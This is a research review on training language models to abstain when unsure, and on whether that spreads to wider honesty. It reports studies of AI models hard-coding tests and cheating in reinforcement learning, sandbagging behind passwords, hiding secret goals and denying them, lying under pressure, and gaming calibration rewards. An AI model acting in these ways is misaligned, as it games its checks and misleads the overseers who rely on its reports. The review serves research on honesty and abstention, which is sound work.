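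Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, tested the idea with traits that no prompt could produce. In one case, the training answers were in French, encoded with a cipher that the model couldn't yet use. In another, the trait was hate speech, which the model refused to write on request. Inoculation prompting failed to suppress either trait. The group then supplied each trait with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they had already trained to produce it. Attaching the adapter during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards suppressed the trait in both cases. The adapter also lowered the model's initial error on the training data, as one would expect if it left less to learn.

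But the table above fits a lesson tied to the request better. When tested with the request, Qwen's rate of hard-coding rose from 31.5% before training to 75.6% after it, so the model had plenty left to learn, and learned it. On plain prompts it hard-coded only 4.9% of the time. Even if it had never done so before training, k would be about 4.9/44.1, or 0.11. For OLMo the same calculation gives at most 0.14. (These are rough figures, since the rates after training also cover slightly reworded requests.)

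Africa and Holmes found more direct evidence by replacing the English request with an invented token that users can't type. They first taught the model what the token meant, then used it as the label for reckless advice about extreme sports. After ordinary training with clean examples, typing the English request made 32% of Qwen's answers to general questions misaligned. With the invented token, the figure was 0.1%. They conclude that the method hides the behaviour behind an input that users can't reach rather than deleting it. An automated search for prompts brought the behaviour back almost fully on Gemma and about halfway on OLMo, but failed on Qwen.

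One result from Wichers and colleagues fits poorly with the claim that the model has less to learn. None of their requests made the pretrained Qwen-2-7B hard-code anything before training, yet the requests still worked. Perhaps the model learned to obey the request early in training and then had little left to learn. It could not have done this with the cipher.

Both processes therefore seem to occur. Africa and Holmes probably found such a strong split because the clean examples directly teach the model that prompts without the request call for different behaviour. When every training prompt contains the request, there is stronger evidence that the model has less to learn, though the conditionalization results show that part of what it learns can become conditional on even an irrelevant sentence.

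### What this implies for abstention

Inoculation lowers a trait compared with training on the same data without the request, but it doesn't generally push the trait below its level before training. If abstention works the same way, a model trained with an instruction will abstain less on plain questions than one trained with a hidden penalty, but not necessarily less than the original model. Training with the instruction would then be a poor way to change the model's default behaviour, but it wouldn't make that behaviour worse.

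If instructing a model to abstain during training works by leaving it less to learn, spillover should be small in models that already follow the instruction, such as GPT-5 mini. In Zong and colleagues' experiment, a simple instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain made GPT-5 mini abstain too often even before training, so training could mostly improve which questions it abstained on.

At the other extreme, the small Granite model that Jha and colleagues trained almost never abstained on competition mathematics even when instructed to, so they first fine-tuned it on examples that included abstentions. This stage closely resembles an inoculation experiment, because it was supervised fine-tuning with a request for the behaviour in the prompt. But the request had almost no effect before training, so the model still had nearly everything to learn. If what matters is how much the model had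 left to learn, most of the new caution should have spread to problems without the instruction, but if the model associated abstaining with the instruction, little of it should have. Testing this model without the instruction would therefore be a better way to distinguish the two accounts than running the same test on GPT-5 mini.

The Spanish and French mixture resembles abstention training in which plain questions are scored only for accuracy. The Spanish half included a language request and corresponds to the "I don't know" answers, while the French half had no request and corresponds to the guesses. The trained model spoke French when nobody requested a language, which supports the expectation that the abstention model would guess on plain questions.

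The wording of the instruction should also matter. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* reports that training with many rephrasings of a request can restore the wanted trait on ordinary prompts, but also brings back more of the unwanted one. Rephrasing the abstention instruction during training might therefore make the model more cautious when the instruction is absent. Varying the confidence target, as He and colleagues did, differs from rephrasing because the model needs to know the target to respond correctly.

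### When the trait appears without the request

Models trained to show a trait on request can also show it without the request. Dymkiewicz and colleagues trained models in six set-ups, with unwanted traits that included poetic style, sycophancy and dangerous medical advice. Under ordinary inoculation prompting, some of the unwanted behaviour still appeared when the prompt didn't request it. Clean examples reduced this leakage in all six set-ups. They were only 5% of the data, but the researchers repeated them to fill 25% of the training.

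The researchers then corrupted the data in two ways. Pairing ordinary prompts with answers that had the unwanted trait greatly increased leakage, while pairing the request with clean answers made little difference. A model's default behaviour thus depends mainly on the answers it is trained on under ordinary prompts. In instruction-conditioned training for abstention, the data may include no ordinary prompts, or only questions where guessing is rewarded.

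Leakage also grows with training in some cases. In preliminary experiments on hard-coding and toxic replies, Wichers and colleagues found that more training steps made inoculation less effective. They suspect that long training overrides the model's original understanding of the request. Longer abstention training might similarly make a model more cautious when the instruction is absent.

Prompts that only resemble the training instruction can bring a trait back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. When asked its name in that format, a model trained without inoculation answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, seven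 of the ten gave that name at most 1% of the time. With the training instruction, the models almost always gave it. They also gave it at substantial rates with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0% in some models to 90% in others.

This is a hidden danger when the trait is harmful, but it could be partly useful for abstention, since a request such as "please be accurate" might be close enough to the training instruction to make the model cautious. It could also make the model erratic. If an opposite instruction can trigger a trait, "don't worry about being unsure" might produce more abstentions, at least in a model that never trained on permission to guess. The model could also behave quite differently for a company that puts a line about honesty in its system prompt than for a user who sends the question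 alone.

### Reinforcement learning changes the role of the request

Tan and colleagues, Wichers and colleagues, and Dubiński and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, whereas most of the abstention training discussed so far uses reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers. A request to cheat can't change how many bad answers a fine-tuning dataset contains, but in reinforcement learning it makes the model cheat more often, so there is more cheating for the reward to strengthen.

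The available results are correspondingly weaker. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a test of inoculation prompting during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The trained models still cheated on 23% of tasks under a default system prompt, 45% under a "helpful" one and 39% under one meant to discourage cheating. These figures have uncertainties of 10 to 17 percentage points, but the paper concludes that the method works only partially and inconsistently. Africa and Holmes also describe its protection against cheating in reinforcement learning as partial, but they report that Anthropic has used it in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

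If cheating that a model learns on request spreads to ordinary prompts under reinforcement learning, abstention learned on request may spread too. This is the best reason in the inoculation literature to expect more spillover than the Spanish experiment suggests. But there is little evidence for it, and cheating earns a high reward on ordinary coding tasks if the model finds it, while abstaining on a question without the instruction earns nothing extra unless the developer rewards it there.

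In reinforcement learning, too, an instruction to abstain can leave the model less to learn. If the model already follows the instruction so well that all eight of its responses to a hopeless question are "I don't know", the rewards don't differ and GRPO gives the model nothing to learn from that question. The question therefore cannot affect how the model behaves without the instruction. But unlike fine-tuning, reinforcement learning can only strengthen abstentions that the model already produces when instructed, and the instruction failed to produce them with Granite on mathematics.

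Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own answers, which is partway to reinforcement learning. They instructed GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then trained it on 6,000 of these answers with the same instruction. For comparison, they separately trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers written by Qwen3-32B. They then tested both trained models on eight unrelated, open-ended questions. With the training instruction present, the model trained on its own answers gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% for the model trained on Qwen's. With a similar but harmless instruction, or one to give right answers, the model trained on its own answers showed no misalignment.

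A model gives its own answers a fairly high probability, so it has less to learn from them. In further tests with DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B, misalignment increased as the training answers became less probable under the model, though switching Qwen to its own answers did little to reduce misalignment. Reinforcement learning also trains on the model's own answers. If this result carries over, a model that already abstains when instructed should change less, with or without the instruction, than one that has to imitate abstentions from another source.

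Including written reasoning in the training data may tie a behaviour more closely to the instruction that requests it. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on wrong trivia answers from Qwen3-32B, with and without the reasoning that had led to them. Under the training instruction, 3.1% of the model's answers were misaligned when the data included the reasoning and 6.3% when the researchers removed it. In an earlier version, where Qwen had answered without reasoning, the figure was 18.4%. The researchers suggest that the reasoning helps because it gives an innocent explanation for the wrong answer, such as that the user wants one. A model in abstention training may likewise write that the prompt demands 75% confidence and that it is less sure than that. This would tie the abstention to a requirement that is absent from a plain question, although no one in these experiments trained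 a model to abstain.

### Abstention depends on the model's own accuracy

A model trained to reply in Spanish does so whatever the question, while a good abstainer has to answer some questions and decline others. This difference alone doesn't rule out inoculation. In another experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on restaurant reviews in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a high rating, then tested it on reviews where the pattern was reversed. Asking the model during training to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned ambiance recovered most of the accuracy lost to the false pattern. Instructions that named food or shoe size instead did much worse. The model had therefore tied the request to a rule that applied only to particular inputs.

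But unlike a review's mention of ambiance, the model's chance of being right isn't visible in the text. Before training, an instruction to abstain when unsure can make a model say "I don't know" more often, but it can't give the model a missing ability to recognise its own errors. Similarly, no prompt could elicit the cipher before training, and inoculation prompting didn't stop the model from learning it. This suggests that training with the abstention instruction wouldn't confine an improvement in judgement to prompts that include the instruction.

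Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern in another experiment, where the prompt suppressed the trait it named but left other learned behaviour in place. They trained models on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Once the prompt was removed, the models became much less malicious in general but still showed the narrow behaviour.

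An abstention instruction names the act of declining, so the model's better judgement might carry over to questions asked without the instruction while its habit of declining does not. None of the inoculation experiments tests this, and the false-agreement results are a reason not to rely too heavily on the comparison. Agreement also requires the model to check whether an answer is right, and the request's effect on false agreement was small in one of the newer models, absent in another, and sensitive to a single word in the original experiment.

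## Does learning to say "I don't know" make a model more honest in other ways?

Abstention training rewards a model for not making up answers it probably doesn't have, such as Adam Kalai's birthday. It may or may not make the model more honest when it does have the right information. For example, a model whose system prompt tells it to play down safety problems might assure a driver that his grinding brakes are fine, even though it may have enough information to tell that they aren't.

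### Ignorance and lying

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's own belief. Researchers infer that belief from what the model says when the prompt gives it no reason to lie. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study, uses a similar definition and excludes genuine errors. A model that consistently names Toronto as the capital of France is mistaken but not lying.

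A made-up birthday is somewhere between a lie and an honest mistake. The model doesn't firmly believe the date, and might call it doubtful if shown the answer again. Wang and colleagues count a mistake as dishonest if the model can recognise it as a mistake, so some hallucinations are lies by their definition, and abstention training should reduce those. The training doesn't directly discourage lying about things the model knows well.

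Work on abstention often uses "honesty" to mean only admitting ignorance. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025), for example, a model loses honesty when fine-tuning makes it invent answers to questions beyond its knowledge, and recovers it after only 60 more training steps. A model can gain or lose honesty in this sense without lying more or less often.

A model can lie even while accurately reporting, in the same response, its doubt about the answer. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had models report how likely each answer was to be true and, separately, how firmly they could defend it. When the prompt requested a false answer, Qwen3-32B's reported chance of being right fell by about 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its rating of how firmly it could defend the answer fell less. Low reported belief separated deceptive answers from others with a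 score of up to 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and up to 0.89 when no prompt had requested the deception.

"I don't know" can be a lie if the model does know the answer. *The MASK Benchmark* separates evasions and refusals from honest answers, but one of its scores is 1 minus the share of examples with a lie, so a model that declined every question would get a perfect score on that measure.

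*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that both failures became more common in Llama 3 8B after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people are likely to prefer. False assurances that something had a desirable feature rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the model had no information about the feature, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when it had information that the feature was missing. But the reward probably favoured good news in both cases, so this is weak evidence that reducing one failure would reduce the other.

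A generally honest model would abstain without being asked, admit mistakes, and disclose things it has some reason to hide, and it would do so across subjects. In *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert Persona LLMs*, models playing a human professional disclosed that they were AI at the first prompt 30.8% of the time as a financial adviser and 3.5% of the time as a neurosurgeon, perhaps because they had learned disclaimers for finance but not for medicine. The model's admissions would also have to be true. In *Did you lie?* (2026), an ordinary copy of Llama 3.3 70B answered yes when asked whether it had a hidden objective, although nobody had given it one.

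### Anthropic's honesty training

Wang and colleagues wanted a method that makes a model more truthful even where nobody can check its answers, so they trained on material unrelated to the five settings they tested.

| Setting | Model | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Lies in a role, such as a campaign worker asked about a broken promise |
| Harm Pressure | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Picks wrong answers when the user states a harmful purpose |
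| Password Lock | Claude Sonnet 3.7, fine-tuned | Gets mathematics problems wrong unless the prompt contains a password |
| Secret Side Constraint | Claude Sonnet 3.7, fine-tuned | Follows an encrypted instruction and denies knowing about it |
| Auditing game | Claude Haiku 3.5, fine-tuned | Exploits flaws in the models that score its answers, and denies having such a goal |

For the training data, the researchers generated about 10,000 system prompts that encourage deception, such as one telling a car-repair assistant to downplay critical failures. In half of the data, a user asks whether the assistant has deceptive goals, and the assistant says yes and describes them. In the other half, the assistant has already given a misleading answer and admits this when the user asks. Claude wrote the honest replies under an extra instruction not to deceive and to admit when it was unsure. The published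 training examples leave that instruction out, so the model learns to be honest even when the prompt encourages deception.

This fine-tuning raised the average honesty rate across the five settings from 27% to 52%. Also prompting the models to be honest during the test raised it to 65%. Three of the models had learned to lie through fine-tuning, so any further training might have made them forget how to lie. Wang and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning on computer code, general instructions and web text, and found that the honesty data had a clearly larger effect.

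Results varied widely between tests. The best combination of training and prompting reached about 80% or more on MASK, Harm Pressure and Secret Side Constraint. In the auditing game, honesty training reached only 36%, compared with 10% for prompting alone. The average starting point of 27% is partly a result of the test design. Harm Pressure used questions that Claude answered correctly in a neutral context and wrongly in a harmful one, so Claude's initial honesty there was 0%. It is less clear whether the Password Lock model was lying, since it called 40% of its right solutions wrong, as well as 77% of its wrong ones.

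Training improved the detection of lies less than it improved honesty. Models asked to judge their own statements already scored 0.82 on the scale from 0.5 to 1, and the best method reached 0.88. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) later trained detectors on lies from open models and found that the detectors barely beat simple prompting on unfamiliar cases.

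So honesty training can carry over from one kind of lie to others. But all five settings test the model on things it knows, or that the researchers have grounds to think it knows, so the results don't show whether it became more willing to admit ignorance. The training prompts also gave the model a reason to deceive, which it doesn't have when asked for an obscure person's birthday.

### From factual errors to hidden objectives

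A second method, called self-report fine-tuning, starts closer to abstention, with factual questions. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) wrote 385 school-level questions and made two short conversations from each, one in which the assistant answers correctly and one in which it answers wrongly. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on all 770 conversations, including the wrong answers.

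The researchers then gave the model longer tasks with an ordinary goal and a hidden one, which the system prompt told it to keep confidential. In one task, it acted as a tutor while trying to get the user to open a suspicious link. Afterwards, an interrogator asked whether it had hidden goals. They scored the replies by F1, which is 1 only if the model admits every hidden goal and never claims one it doesn't have. GPT-4.1 scored 0 before the training and 0.98 after it. When asked four questions in a row, the trained model revealed 28% to 100% of the details of its hidden goal, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none.

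The habit generalized far beyond the training data, which never mentioned goals or secrets. It did not generalize this way when Li and colleagues trained the model only on the admissions and not on the wrong answers. Detection then fell sharply on two of the four tasks, and the model revealed no details on any of them. GPT-4.1 had already judged about 98% of such answers correctly before any training, so it had little to learn from the admissions alone.

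The effect on hidden goals also depended on whether the admissions matched the model's beliefs. Li and colleagues took very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong every time, usually with the same answer. Training it to correctly call those answers false largely removed the effect, while training it to call them true restored much of it. Abstention rewards depend on whether an answer is right. For a well-calibrated model, this usually agrees with its own estimate, but on questions where the model is confidently wrong, the reward favors "I don't know" over an answer the model believes. If the same pattern holds for abstention, training on those questions would do little for honesty elsewhere.

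Part of the result may reflect a general drop in obedience rather than more honesty, because confessing meant disobeying the system prompt. When a user's request conflicted with the system prompt, the trained model followed the system prompt 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this contributed but doesn't account for the whole change, and they suggest testing models in situations where an honest answer breaks no instruction.

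### When the training prompt requests the admission

In an appendix, Li and colleagues repeated the training three times, each time with a different short system prompt added to every conversation. The tests didn't include these prompts. The table gives the share of hidden details that each model revealed in the four tasks. The secret goals in these tasks were to favour an expensive airline, share someone's location, promote a link and obtain an email address.

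| Added to the training prompts | Airline | Location | Link | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% | 100% | 28% | 55% |
| Always admit factual mistakes when asked | 27% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Value honesty above all else | 88% | 100% | 63% | 68% |
| Always insist that the answer was correct | 100% | 100% | 35% | 46% |

Of the studies discussed here, this one is the closest to the missing abstention experiment. Models were trained with an instruction to make an admission, and when the instruction was removed, their honesty had spread less than that of models trained without one. In two tasks, it hadn't spread to the details of the hidden goal at all. This would be expected if the instruction left the model less to learn, as in inoculation prompting. "Answer only if you are more than 75% confident" is also a narrow request, so it might limit the spread of caution in the same way.

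However, the comparison measures how far the effect spread to a different behaviour. It doesn't show whether the model stopped admitting factual mistakes when the instruction was absent, and GPT-4.1 almost always admitted them before training. The other rows are harder to explain. If prompts worked only by leaving less to learn, the request to value honesty should have weakened the effect, but it strengthened it in two tasks. The instruction never to back down should have strengthened it most, but did so in only one task. Li and colleagues conclude that the effect of such prompts probably has to be worked out case by case.

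### Training on the model's own mistakes

Self-report fine-tuning inadvertently teaches the model to give wrong answers, because the training data include planted wrong answers. On new questions like those in its training, the model was wrong 39% of the time. It admitted errors more readily but also made more false statements, so training can improve one part of honesty while worsening another.

Chaurasia, Tan and Li (2026) tried to remove this side effect by using GPT-4.1's own mistakes. They asked it each multiple-choice question ten times and kept the questions it got right between 40% and 80% of the time. One version of the training data used wrong options that the model never chose, and the other used the model's own wrong answers to the same questions. In the main pair of datasets, each version had 1,188 examples from 594 questions. A second pair used 488 questions in a free-answer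 format.

The change did protect the model's accuracy. The researchers used SimpleQA questions that the original model could answer correctly and tested the two free-answer versions on them. The one trained on planted errors got 48% wrong and the one trained on its own mistakes got 11% wrong. (They give the original model's own error rate as 9% in one place and "essentially 0%" in another.)

But most of the wider honesty disappeared when training used the model's own mistakes instead of planted errors. In one test, the researchers presented a right or wrong answer as the model's own, told the model to argue for it and conceal any mistake, and then asked whether the answer was true. The score was the rate at which the model rejected wrong answers minus the rate at which it rejected right ones. It was 48 points after training on planted errors and 5 after training on the model's own mistakes,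 no better than the untrained model. On two of the hidden-goal tasks from the original study, training on planted errors gave almost perfect detection, while training on the model's own mistakes did far worse.

Perhaps the model believes its own mistakes, so disowning them teaches it nothing about honesty. Chaurasia and colleagues compared training on mistakes the model made only occasionally with training on ones it held strongly, and both worked about equally well for detecting hidden goals. This fits poorly with the earlier finding about belief, but the sample was small and they used a single test. They also considered whether the model had only learned to disown its own answers. It rejected other wrong answers 89% of the time, the same rate as the model trained on planted errors. They found little conclusive evidence for any explanation, and all their results come from GPT-4.1, mostly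 with one random seed.

### What carries over to abstention

These studies train a model to admit something afterward, when a user asks. A model must decide whether to abstain before it answers, and the studies described earlier reward abstention using a stated or fixed penalty. The results therefore show that some honesty training transfers, but not that training a model to abstain when instructed does.

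The similarities between the two kinds of training suggest that learning to abstain may do little for honesty elsewhere. Reinforcement learning for abstention uses the model's own answers and mistakes, as did the version of self-report training that hardly transferred. Its prompts contain a narrow request, which reduced transfer in Li and colleagues' appendix. They also give the model no reason to conceal anything, so it doesn't practise being honest under pressure. But abstention training doesn't plant false answers, and it changes what a model does when it would otherwise have guessed. If guessing and concealing share a cause inside the model, that change could still have a wider effect.

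None of the studies discussed here trains a model to abstain and then measures whether it lies less or discloses more. Researchers could test this by asking Abstain-R1 and the model it was trained from the MASK questions. They would have to count truthful answers, lies and evasions separately, because a model that had only learned to say "I don't know" more often would lie less without telling the truth more often.

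## Which training designs would make abstention the default?

To make a model abstain on plain questions, a developer can include such questions in the training or use software to decide, after the model has answered, whether to withhold the answer. Neither design relies on abstention carrying over from prompts that contain an instruction.

If a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly (q = 0.3), a guess earns 0.3 points on average under right-or-wrong scoring, and an abstention earns 0. If an error loses 1 point, the guess averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so abstaining is better. Over ten such questions, a model that abstains gives up three right answers and avoids seven wrong ones on average. The table shows how five designs treat this question when the user adds no instruction.

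| Design | What the training favours on the plain question | Response at q = 0.3, if the design works | Tests on abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess only on request | Abstaining when unsure | "I don't know" | None known |
| Omit the instruction from some examples | Abstaining when unsure | "I don't know" | None known |
| Context distillation | Copying the instructed response | "I don't know", as often as with the instruction | None known |
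| Permanent system prompt | Nothing, since the instruction is always there | "I don't know", while the prompt is in place | Several, with mixed results |
| Stated probability, threshold afterwards | A guess with an honest probability | A guess marked 30%, which software withholds | Several, with better calibration but uneven transfer |

### Guessing only on request

One option is to make guessing, rather than abstaining, the behaviour that needs an instruction. Training would score answers as simply right or wrong when the prompt includes "make your best guess", and would penalise errors when it doesn't. At q = 0.3, the model then gets the most reward by guessing when told to and abstaining otherwise.

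Kalai and colleagues describe the model they want in these terms, and compare it to people, who guess more in exams than in everyday life. They don't train one, and no published experiment seems to have done so. GPT-5-mini comes close to the pattern, since it abstains on most plain SimpleQA questions and almost never when told to guess. In the same test, o4-mini almost always guessed, abstaining on 2.6% of plain questions and on 0.4% when told to guess. The article doesn't explain what in OpenAI's training made the two models differ. RLEC, the method that trained a model to follow stated targets, covers half of this design, because some of its prompts set the target to 0, but it lacks plain prompts with a penalty.

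The developer has to choose the penalty for a wrong answer, which sets the model's default level of caution. With a penalty of 0.25 points, a guess with probability q = 0.3 of being correct earns an expected 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.125 points, so the model should answer.

In practice, reinforcement learning can strengthen only abstentions that the model already writes. If the model abstains in 1% of its responses to plain questions, a group of eight responses contains an abstention only 8% of the time. For the Granite model that abstained on 0.03% of mathematics problems, only about one group in 400 would contain one. No prompt in this design encourages abstaining, so the developer would need to start with a model that already abstains occasionally, or first fine-tune the model on examples of abstention.

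### Leaving the instruction out of some examples

The second design removes the instruction to abstain from a share of the prompts, perhaps a quarter, and penalises errors on every prompt. The guess at q = 0.3 loses 0.4 points on average with or without the instruction.

This may solve the starting problem. If the instruction raises the abstention rate to 20% of responses, 83% of groups will contain at least one abstention. If even a little of that caution spreads to plain questions, the penalty there can strengthen it. No published study appears to have tried this with abstention. In the inoculation experiments, however, the training answers given under ordinary prompts largely determined the models' default behaviour, even when such examples were a small part of the data.

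The plain examples would have to vary a lot. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, to answer or abstain according to a threshold stated in the prompt. The model stopped abstaining when Moon added a single line to the prompt. It also didn't consistently follow thresholds it hadn't been trained on. A version trained at four thresholds instead of two answered less often as the threshold rose, but it still failed a test that Moon had specified in advance, mainly because its decisions didn't agree well enough with its training rule. Moon added a line, whereas the missing experiment would remove one, and the four-threshold version was trained only once. Still, the result shows that a trained habit of abstaining can depend on details of the prompt. A model trained on only two templates, one with the instruction and one without, might do no better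 on a question in the middle of a long conversation.

A developer can combine the two designs by using some prompts with an instruction to be cautious, some with an instruction to guess and some with neither.

### Copying the instructed response

Context distillation uses the instruction to produce training data, then leaves it out of the prompts used for fine-tuning. In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) give a model the instructions and a task, let it reason and answer, and then fine-tune the same model to give that final answer from the task alone. They report that this works for abstract instructions, step-by-step reasoning and worked examples. When the task was to turn questions into database queries, it beat direct training on the examples by 9%.

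For abstention, the developer would ask the question at q = 0.3 with "answer only if you are more than 75% confident" in the prompt. If the model replied "I don't know" in nine samples out of ten, fine-tuning on all the samples with the instruction deleted would teach it to abstain on the plain question about 90% of the time. This distillation removes the request so that the model has to learn the behaviour itself. It is the reverse of inoculation prompting, which adds a request to the training examples so that the model has less to learn.

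The method needs no answer key or scoring, because the model learns to copy its own instructed behaviour. It could cover requests that a program can't grade, such as a history question inside a draft email. But the copied behaviour can be no better than the original. Llama 3 8B answered almost nothing when told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, and distilling that behaviour would make it abstain on almost every question by default. A developer would do better to train the model to follow the instruction well first, for example with RLEC, then pick one target and distil the responses, though this combination is also untested.

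*When Context Returns* (2026) reports that putting the original context back into a distilled model's prompt made the model less accurate in most of the settings tested, and sometimes overturned answers that were right without it. So a user who adds "say so if you aren't sure" to the prompt of a model that already does this might get worse judgement. The proposed remedy is to train the model to respond the same way with the context as without it. That suits an instruction the model has fully absorbed, but applying it to every instruction about confidence would also teach the model to ignore a user who asks for a guess.

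### Keeping the instruction in the system prompt

A company that runs a chatbot can put the instruction in the system prompt of every conversation. The model then gets the same instruction as in training, so abstention doesn't have to generalise to questions asked without it. *CalibraRL* keeps its instruction in the prompt after training, telling the model to answer only when confident and otherwise to reply "I don't know". Mohamadi and colleagues also told their models in every training prompt that they could abstain, so anyone using those models would be wise to keep that line.

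With a target of 75% in the system prompt, a guess at q = 0.3 has an expected score of 0.3 − 3 × 0.7 = −1.8, so the model should abstain. If another company builds a product on the same model and replaces the system prompt with its own, that calculation no longer applies, and the model may guess. A user can also override the instruction by asking for an answer regardless, though in that case the user often wants a guess.

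Even when the prompt includes an instruction to abstain, it can control abstention only crudely. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on factual questions. When the prompt stated a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. The model should abstain at both thresholds when q = 0.3, but when q = 0.7 it should answer at 50% and abstain at 90%. A prompt like this one gets much the same response at both thresholds. Without the line, some models declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which no fixed estimate of q could justify. This affected up to 40% of the questions for a single model.

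A company may also have to rewrite the prompt for each model, since the threshold wording that Kumaran and colleagues used for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B. Prompting also fails to prevent some errors, because an instruction to abstain when uncertain has no effect on a model that is confident in a false passage. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) covers small models that answer from retrieved passages. In one condition, a plausible wrong answer replaced the correct one in the passage. The models were supposed to abstain, but, as the title indicates, prompting didn't get them to do so reliably.

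### Rewarding an honest probability

In the fifth design, the model gives an answer and a probability p that the answer is right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) calls its version RLCR, for Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus a Brier score, which is the squared difference between p and that 1 or 0. Wu and colleagues used the same reward after their attempt with stated targets failed.

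| Stated probability p | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average at q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |

The truthful figure, 0.3, earns the most, because the average reward falls by the squared gap between p and q.

The reward is also closely related to the confidence target. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that such rewards can be built by averaging Kalai and colleagues' penalty scheme over all targets. The Brier version gives each target t a weight of 2(1 − t). In effect, a model that states 0.3 gets the score it would have earned by answering at every target below 30% and abstaining at every target above it. Each response therefore trains the model on all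 targets at once, and the prompt contains no target that the model could ignore.

The point for a right answer matters as much as the Brier score. With the Brier score alone, an honest guess at q = 0.3 earns −0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking and found that it can occur on real datasets. They show that the combined reward is safe only if the Brier score has a weight of at most 1. With a weight of 2, an honest guess at q = 0.3 earns 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 on average, which is again less than the deliberate error earns.

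Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions with none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs removed. They tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Right, HotpotQA | Calibration error | Right, six other sets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
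| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong rewards | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR lowered accuracy by about 1 point and almost eliminated the calibration error. On the other datasets the error was still 0.21, about half what it was before training. The probabilities were only moderately good at ranking answers. On HotpotQA, a right answer had a higher probability than a wrong answer about 69% of the time, where chance is 50%. A prompt couldn't replace the reward. Telling the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

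Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. To test how useful the probabilities attached to answers were, they withheld every answer whose probability was below a threshold and varied the threshold from 0 to 1. They then compared the overall ratio of right to wrong answers with the ratio when the model answered everything. The logarithm of the improvement was 0.806 for the version of their model that gives a probability for each step of a solution and multiplies them, 0.802 for the version that gives one probability per answer, and 0.207 for GPT-5. The last two columns below are calculated from the first two, assuming the logarithm is natural.

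| Model | Right when it answers everything | Log-scale gain | Right answers per wrong one, no threshold | Right answers per wrong one, with thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' model | 38.5% | 0.806 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.207 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

The small model gained far more from withholding its doubtful answers, but GPT-5 still gave more right answers for each wrong one. The comparison also favours the small model because it was trained on mathematics problems with this same reward, while Wu and colleagues only prompted GPT-5 for a probability.

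The ability partly transferred to SimpleQA, where the small model gets just 5.8% of questions right. The gain rose from 0.066 before training to 0.411 after it, close to GPT-5's 0.498. But Wu and colleagues report that if the developer withheld every answer below 50% confidence, the trained model would make the right choice on 54% of questions, either by showing a right answer or by withholding a wrong one. It would therefore still show wrong answers to at least 40% of questions. Always abstaining would be the right choice on 94%.

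### From a probability to an abstention

A model trained to report honest probabilities has no incentive to abstain if an abstention earns 0. A guess with an honest probability q earns q² on average (0.09 at q = 0.3), which is never below 0, so guessing is always at least as good. Wu and colleagues even prompted their models for a "best guess" in their experiments. If a user asks such a model a plain question and q is 0.3, it may give its guess with 30% beside it. It may also give the guess alone, because the training prompts explicitly requested the probability and the user's question doesn't. Software then has to request the probability, compare it with a threshold and replace low-probability answers with abstentions.

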